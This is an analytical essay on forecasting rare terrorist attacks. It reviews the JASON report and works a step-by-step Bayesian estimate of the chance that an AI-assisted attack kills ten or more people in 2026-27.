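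An alert that is wrong 1,100 times for each time it is right can still be useful, because it raises the probability of a plot about ninetyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If checking an alert takes an hour, finding one plot takes about 1,100 hours, which is worthwhile if the plot would have killed dozens of people. But if each alert led to an armed raid, the police would raid more than a thousand innocent people for every plotter. A developer using this sign to screen 100 million chatbot accounts would get a million false alerts and 900 real ones, so the first check would have to be quick and mild.

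The same arithmetic explains how investigators come to suspect innocent people. The anthrax task force examined more than 1,000 suspects. If one of 1,000 was guilty, a sign with these error rates would flag about ten innocent people, and anyone it flagged would have only an 8 percent chance of being the culprit. One early suspect was Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the army laboratory. He'd had access to the right strain of anthrax and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it, though an infection explained the prescriptions. The genetic tests cleared him because he had never had access to the batch they identified.

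Sarin residue beside an Aum site had almost no innocent explanation, so its false-alert rate was close to zero and fear of a false alarm was a poor reason to wait.

Repeated false alarms also wear out the people who receive them. China's government predicted an earthquake at Haicheng in 1975 but gave no warning of the Tangshan earthquake the next year, which killed about a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, more than 30 widely publicised warnings in China all proved wrong, and the disruption was so costly that the government introduced penalties for inaccurate predictions. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) recounts this history and lists false alarms among the main criticisms of attempts to forecast terrorism.

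### The JASON report

The US Defense Department asked JASON, its panel of independent scientists, whether scientific models could accurately predict terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The panel found "no credible approach" in the published work. It argued mainly that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has never occurred, and that nobody should rely on a model that hasn't been validated. Terrorists also make prediction harder by changing their plans when they learn what the authorities are watching for, and they may deliberately send false signals.

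The panel also criticized how people claim success. A forecaster who makes 100 predictions with 1 percent accuracy will probably be right at least once, and after 11 September many people pointed to correct warnings without counting the wrong ones. Testing a model on old data works only once, because adjusting the model after seeing the results turns the test data into training data.

Exercises had a related flaw. In one planned game, officials from several agencies would spend a month sharing clues, with at least three attacks hidden in the data, so the players would know there was something to find. JASON suggested running such games many times and including attacks in only a few, so that players would usually be right to conclude that nothing was happening. This would measure false alarms as well as detections, and AI developers could test their monitoring for misuse in the same way.

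JASON's main recommendation was to break the problem into smaller questions that researchers can test. For example, instead of asking how to end terrorism, they could test whether rewarding the families of people who renounce terrorism makes those people less likely to return to it after prison. For AI misuse, a developer could count how many people come back under other names after it bans their accounts.

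The JASON panel also suggested extrapolating from small, common events to large, rare ones. It said such a model must predict small events that happen often enough to check and specify how their frequency relates to that of large events, and that there must be reasons to think the same process produces both. Fitting a power law to past attacks, the panel calculated about a 7 percent chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September within ten years. Clauset and Woodard later forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance if attacks continued at their recent pace. Their forecast was higher mainly because they expected 2,000 deadly attacks a year, while the panel had assumed about 240.

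JASON warned, alongside its 7 percent estimate, that the number of attacks might change and that the smooth curve was probably a blend of several different ones. Above all, it warned that a kind of attack that has never happened, such as terrorists using a nuclear weapon, might be much more likely than the curve implies. An AI-assisted attack by a new method would be missing from the curve for the same reason.

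The JASON panel thought it unreasonable to predict a particular attack but legitimate to estimate the probability of some attack over a decade, as seismologists do for earthquakes. Aftergood (2009), in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, overstated the panel's caution by summarising its report as discouraging attempts to predict attacks or their likelihood.

### Replies to the sceptics

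Some social scientists answered that reliable prediction was the wrong standard. According to a RAND report quoted by JASON, analysis of terrorism should often aim to understand what is possible and perhaps estimate rough odds. JASON replied that many scientific models predict only probabilities, and that scientists still test them. JASON's argument is stronger when there are many forecasts to score. For a single rare event, though, a test could take centuries, as the comparison of 0.1 and 1 percent forecasts showed, so rough odds may be the best anyone can offer.

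Chesser's collection, which came from the programme that later asked for the JASON study, conceded that rare events are almost impossible to predict. Its contributors hoped instead to make surprise less likely by guarding against mental habits that lead analysts to dismiss unfamiliar explanations. The Matsumoto case supports this approach, since the police needed a wider list of suspects more than a better model. But the contributors had little evidence that their techniques worked, and JASON wanted to see false-alarm rates before anyone relied on such techniques.

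Alon Orlitsky's work on terrorism in some 12,000 cities is a stronger reply because he could check his predictions against real attacks. This meets JASON's demand for testable pieces, but the method works only because the events are spread over so many places. At the same National Academies workshop, the statistician David Aldous pointed out that the method leaves out what people know about the cities themselves. Orlitsky agreed that such methods can fail when someone is competing against the forecaster, as terrorists do.

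Officials who reject every untested model still have to act on some forecast. The Japanese police acted on an unstated forecast that the 1994 sarin attack in Matsumoto was a one-off, while American officials set budgets on the unstated assumption that more attacks would follow the 2001 anthrax letters. Writing down a probability wouldn't have made either forecast right, but colleagues could have challenged it and revised it as new evidence arrived or years passed without an attack.

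JASON proposed collecting better evidence on biological terrorism by recording hoaxes, threats, attempts to obtain restricted materials, failed attacks and small successful ones, then testing whether the more common events predict the rarer ones. Leitenberg had complained that people inflated the threat by counting hoaxes as biological incidents, and the proposal avoids this as long as each kind of event is counted separately. For AI misuse, the categories could be flagged conversations, banned accounts, foiled plots and attacks. Developers hold the data on flagged conversations and banned accounts, while police hold the data on foiled plots, so nobody can yet test whether a rise in one category precedes a rise in the next.

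## What does a complete forecast look like, step by step?

Colleagues can challenge a forecast only if they can see its inputs and arithmetic. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the chance that an attack between 6 December 2026 and 5 December 2027 will kill ten or more people, with published evidence that the attacker used an AI system to plan it. She uses only information published by 5 December 2026.

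### The resolution rule

The forecaster writes the rule for resolving the question before she counts any cases, so that she can't adjust the wording to include a case she favours or exclude an inconvenient one.

1. A person or a non-state group deliberately attacks people, in any country and with any weapon. Linked attacks by the same people within 24 hours count as one.
2. At least ten people other than the attackers die within 30 days, according to police or prosecutors.
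3. Someone who carried out the attack or helped prepare it asked an AI system about its target, weapon, method or timing.
4. Police, prosecutors, a court or the AI's developer say so on the record, or a news organisation publishes the conversations.
5. The attack happens by 5 December 2027, and the evidence appears by 5 December 2028.
6. A named person with no stake in the forecast decides unclear cases.

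She adapted the first clause from the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), which defines a mass public shooting as targeted violence by one or more shooters at public or populated locations. She dropped the restriction to guns because a bombing or a vehicle attack should count too.

Death tolls need a rule because they change and people count them differently. On 10 November 2025 a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. A week later DW (2025) reported at least 10 dead, and The Week (2026) later reported that the bomber had killed himself and 11 others. After a school shooting in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, in April 2026, officials first confirmed nine deaths, then raised the toll to ten the next day, when a victim died in hospital (CBS News' *Eighth grade student kills 10 people, wounds 12*). Without the 30-day rule, two people acting in good faith could have settled that case in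 opposite ways.

The third clause leaves out manifestos, propaganda and conversations about the attacker's feelings, and it doesn't ask whether the AI made a difference.

The fifth clause needs two dates because evidence about an attacker's chatbot use often comes out months after the attack. If the evidence also had to appear by 5 December 2027, the analyst would miss nearly half of the qualifying attacks.

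### The cases since January 2025

| Attack | Deaths, excluding attackers | Evidence about AI | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1 January 2025 | 14 | Smart glasses with AI features, used for filming | No | Left out (see below) |
| Red Fort, Delhi, 10 November 2025 | 11 | A co-accused allegedly asked ChatGPT about rockets and explosives | No | Yes |
| Bondi Beach, Sydney, 14 December 2025 | 15 | None found | No | No |
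| Kahramanmaraş, 15 April 2026 | 10 | None found | No | No |

The strict rule is the one above. The loose rule counts any attack with ten or more deaths if press reports connect anyone involved to an AI system in any way.

Red Fort is the difficult case. Prosecutors filed a charge sheet against ten people in May 2026. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) attributes the ChatGPT allegation to media reports and says it involved research into rockets and explosive mixtures. Telangana Today's *Delhi Red Fort blast* (2026) attributes the allegation to unnamed official sources. The group experimented with rockets, but the weapon that killed people was a car bomb. The strict rule requires evidence about the attack that happened, so the analyst leaves Red Fort out unless the trial produces such evidence.

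Police allege that a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach, and the son faces 15 counts of murder, DW reports. The 14-year-old attacker in Kahramanmaraş left a planning document on his computer, according to T24's *Kahramanmaraş'ta 10 kişinin öldüğü saldırının faili İsa Aras Mersinli* (2026). The city's prosecutors announced the end of their investigation in a press statement that doesn't mention AI (Kahramanmaraş Cumhuriyet Başsavcılığı, *Basın Açıklaması*, 2026).

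The New Orleans attack would satisfy the loose rule, but the analyst doesn't count it. She starts her record in January 2025 because the New Year's Day attacks in New Orleans and Las Vegas drew attention to the subject, and Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting an event that determined when the record starts.

The best-documented uses of a chatbot fall below the threshold. *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026) covers the gunmen at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who each killed fewer than ten people.

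So the count is zero under the strict rule and one under the loose rule. She may have missed cases, especially in wars, where investigators seldom publish what they find on an attacker's phone.

### The prior

With a count of zero or one, the forecast will depend heavily on the prior, so she builds the prior from evidence about smaller attacks. Hadley's tracker listed more than 30 cases of AI assistance in real plots and attacks by July 2026. She assumes that these date from January 2025 onwards and that half of them killed someone. In the RAND-MIPT data, 994 of 13,274 deadly attacks killed ten or more people.

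30 cases / 1.5 years = 20 a year

20 × 1/2 = 10 deadly attacks a year

10 × 994/13,274 = 0.75 attacks a year with ten or more deaths

The assumption that half were deadly is a guess, but it fits the death toll. Fifteen deadly attacks at the historical average of about four deaths each would have killed about 60 people, and Hadley links his cases to more than 70 deaths. The tracker is probably missing cases that were reported late, which would make 0.75 too low. The RAND-MIPT data include the war in Iraq, where large bombings were common, which would make 0.75 too high. She has no good way to measure either error, so she keeps 0.75.

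Mass shootings may be a closer reference class than decades of terrorism, but the forecast would need a count of those with ten or more deaths. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) examines 171 American cases from 1999 to 2024. Dividing 171 by 26 years wouldn't give the annual rate of attacks that deadly, because the list includes only cases with identifiable warning signs and isn't limited to attacks with ten or more deaths.

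For the prior's shape she chooses 1, which gives a 90 percent chance that the rate is between 0.04 and 2.2 a year. That wide range reflects how much she guessed. The prior's exposure is the shape divided by the average:

1 / 0.75 = 1.33 years

### The exposure, corrected for lag

The record runs from 1 January 2025 to 5 December 2026, which is 704 days, or 1.93 years. Some attacks in that period may have involved AI without anyone having published the evidence yet. Four attacks of any size give a rough idea of the lag between an attack and the publication of that evidence.

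| Attack | Evidence of AI use in planning published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 7 January 2025 | 6 days |
| Red Fort (loose rule only) | 22 May 2026, in The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) | 193 days |
| Tumbler Ridge | 26 September 2026, in Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* | About 225 days |
| Florida State | 9 April 2026, by WKMG | 357 days |

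The Tumbler Ridge lag depends on the standard of evidence. Bond's report in April linked the attacker's planning to ChatGPT, but details of the conversations came out in September, so the analyst uses September.

Average lag = (6 + 193 + 225 + 357) / 4 = 195 days, or 0.53 years

Share public so far = 1 − (0.53/1.93) × (1 − exp(−1.93/0.53)) = 0.73

Corrected exposure = 1.93 × 0.73 = 1.41 years

The forecast period needs a similar correction. An attack on the first day of the twelve months would leave two years for the evidence to appear, and one on the last day would leave a year. Averaged over all the days between, the share of qualifying attacks documented in time is

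1 − 0.53 × (exp(−1/0.53) − exp(−2/0.53)) = 0.93

so the twelve months count as 0.93 years.

### Whether to allow growth

A count of zero can't show whether the rate is rising. The nearest measured trend is in Miessler's ledger of hacking, where attacks in which AI only assisted a human rose about 1.7-fold between 2025 and 2026. Those attacks are more like someone consulting a chatbot about an attack than like an AI agent breaking into a network. Some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI, but that would raise the forecast too, because the question depends on published evidence.

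She therefore assumes that the rate grows 1.7-fold a year. Her prior and record give an average rate over roughly the past two years, so she scales that rate up from the middle of the record, 0.97 years before the cut-off date, to the middle of the forecast period, 0.50 years after it.

Gap = 0.97 + 0.50 = 1.47 years

Growth over the gap = 1.7^1.47 = 2.18

Forecast exposure = 0.93 × 2.18 = 2.03 years

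This is a shortcut. Letting the rate rise day by day throughout the record raises the final answer by about one percentage point.

### The answer

The analyst adds the incidents to the prior's shape and the corrected exposure to the prior's exposure.

Shape = 1 + 0 = 1

Exposure = 1.33 + 1.41 = 2.74 years

Average past rate = 1 / 2.74 = 0.36 a year

Chance of no qualifying attack = 2.74 / (2.74 + 2.03) = 0.574

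Chance of at least one = 1 − 0.574 = 43 percent

Under the loose rule, the shape is 2, so the chance of no attack is 0.574², or 0.33, and the forecast chance of an attack is 67 percent. In the table, only one choice changes at a time.

| Choice | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Strict rule, all choices as above | 43% |
| Red Fort counts | 67% |
| Red Fort and New Orleans both count | 81% |
| Prior average of 0.25 a year instead of 0.75 | 27% |
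| Prior average of 2.25 a year | 52% |
| Prior shape of 0.5, same average | 29% |
| Prior shape of 2, same average | 55% |
| No lag correction | 40% |
| Average lag of 12 months | 41% |
| No growth | 25% |
| Rate doubles every year | 48% |
| Rate triples every year | 63% |
| Evidence must appear within the same twelve months | 30% |

Whether Red Fort counts changes the forecast by 24 points, more than any other single decision. The 67 percent may be too low, because a looser rule would admit more future attacks and would need a higher prior to match. Once she has fixed the rule, growth matters most. The forecast runs from 25 percent with no growth to 63 percent if the rate triples every year, and the violent cases on record don't show which is closer.

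The lag between an attack and its documentation hardly changes the forecast, because its two effects nearly cancel. A longer lag makes the absence of recorded attacks weaker evidence that attacks are rare, which raises the forecast. It also makes the next attack less likely to be documented in time, which lowers the forecast.

Changing several choices together widens the range. The forecast is 15 percent with no growth and a prior average of 0.25 a year, and 86 percent if the rate triples every year and Red Fort counts.

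### Two updates

Suppose an attack has met every clause of the rule by 5 January 2027. The question then resolves yes, but the analyst still needs a forecast for the following twelve months. The corrected record has grown to 1.49 years and the growth factor to 2.22.

Shape = 1 + 1 = 2

Exposure = 1.33 + 1.49 = 2.82 years

Forecast exposure = 0.93 × 2.22 = 2.06 years

Chance of at least one more = 1 − (2.82 / (2.82 + 2.06))² = 67 percent

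Suppose instead that six months pass without a qualifying case. On 5 June 2027, the corrected record is 1.91 years and the growth factor is 2.48.

Exposure = 1.33 + 1.91 = 3.24 years

Forecast exposure = 0.93 × 2.48 = 2.31 years

Chance of at least one in the next twelve months = 1 − 3.24 / (3.24 + 2.31) = 42 percent

| Chance of at least one attack in the following twelve months | Now | After an incident next month | After six quiet months |
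|---|---|---|---|
| Rate grows 1.7-fold a year | 43% | 67% | 42% |
| No growth | 25% | 43% | 22% |

One incident raises the forecast by 24 points, while six months without one lower it by one point. Without growth, the forecast rises 18 points after an incident and falls three after six quiet months. The incident has the larger effect because it doubles the posterior's shape parameter, while six quiet months increase its exposure by less than a fifth.

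This imbalance is what a consistent forecaster should expect. In the version without growth, the chance that a qualifying case becomes public within six months is 0.50/3.24, or about 15 percent. A 15 percent chance of moving to about 42 percent and an 85 percent chance of moving to 22 average out to 25, which is where she started. (The 42 is a little below the table's 43 because the incident could come at any time in the six months.)

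Six quiet months barely lower the first row because the analyst assumes that the danger grows over that time, which cancels most of the reduction. Quiet months are also slight evidence against the growth itself, but even two quiet years would favour no growth over 1.7-fold growth by only about 1.6 to 1. She should therefore look for other data on growth, such as yearly counts of foiled plots, instead of waiting for large attacks to show whether the danger is growing.

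The original question behaves differently from a fresh twelve-month forecast, because part of its period has passed. After six quiet months, she has used up the part of the forecast exposure in which an attack would have both happened and become public:

0.50 − 0.53 × (1 − exp(−0.50/0.53)) = 0.18 years

That leaves 0.93 − 0.18 = 0.75 years, and multiplying by the original growth factor of 2.18 gives 1.64. The chance that the question still resolves as yes is 1.64 / (3.24 + 1.64), or 34 percent.

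### Publishing it

The calculation gives 43 percent, but she should publish "about 40 percent" because several inputs are guesses. The range beside it should show how much the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions about the same question. The sensitivity table runs from 25 to 63 percent, excluding the rows that change the rule.

The posterior also gives a different range. Given her other assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate implies a probability between 4 and 89 percent. The 43 percent is already the average over those possibilities. Reporting the range as well would confuse readers, who might think she had no forecast.

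A published version could read:

> There is about a 40 percent chance (25 to 65 percent under other reasonable assumptions) that an attack between 6 December 2026 and 5 December 2027 will kill at least ten people other than the attackers, and that evidence published by 5 December 2028 will show that someone involved used an AI system to plan it. The full resolution rule and the calculation are attached. The forecast uses data up to 5 December 2026. It counts no qualifying attacks since 1 January 2025, though one case is doubtful (Red Fort, Delhi). Its largest assumption is that the rate of qualifying attacks grows 1.7-fold a year. It doesn't estimate how many attacks AI causes. The next review is on 5 June 2027, or sooner if a qualifying attack occurs.

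The forecaster should list the evidence that would change her forecast, and by how much, so that readers can check whether she updates it as she said she would.

| New evidence | New forecast |
|---|---|
| The Delhi trial shows that the group used ChatGPT to plan the car bombing | 67% |
| A recount finds twice as many deadly AI-assisted attacks a year | 49% |
| Yearly counts of plots show no growth | 25% |

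She thinks the first of these has perhaps a 10 percent chance. Giving it that weight would raise today's forecast from 43 to about 45 percent, too little to change the published figure.

The notice should also warn readers not to settle the question early. If no qualifying case is on record by 5 December 2027, the chance that the answer is yes will still be about 18 percent, because evidence about an attack that autumn could take another year to come out.
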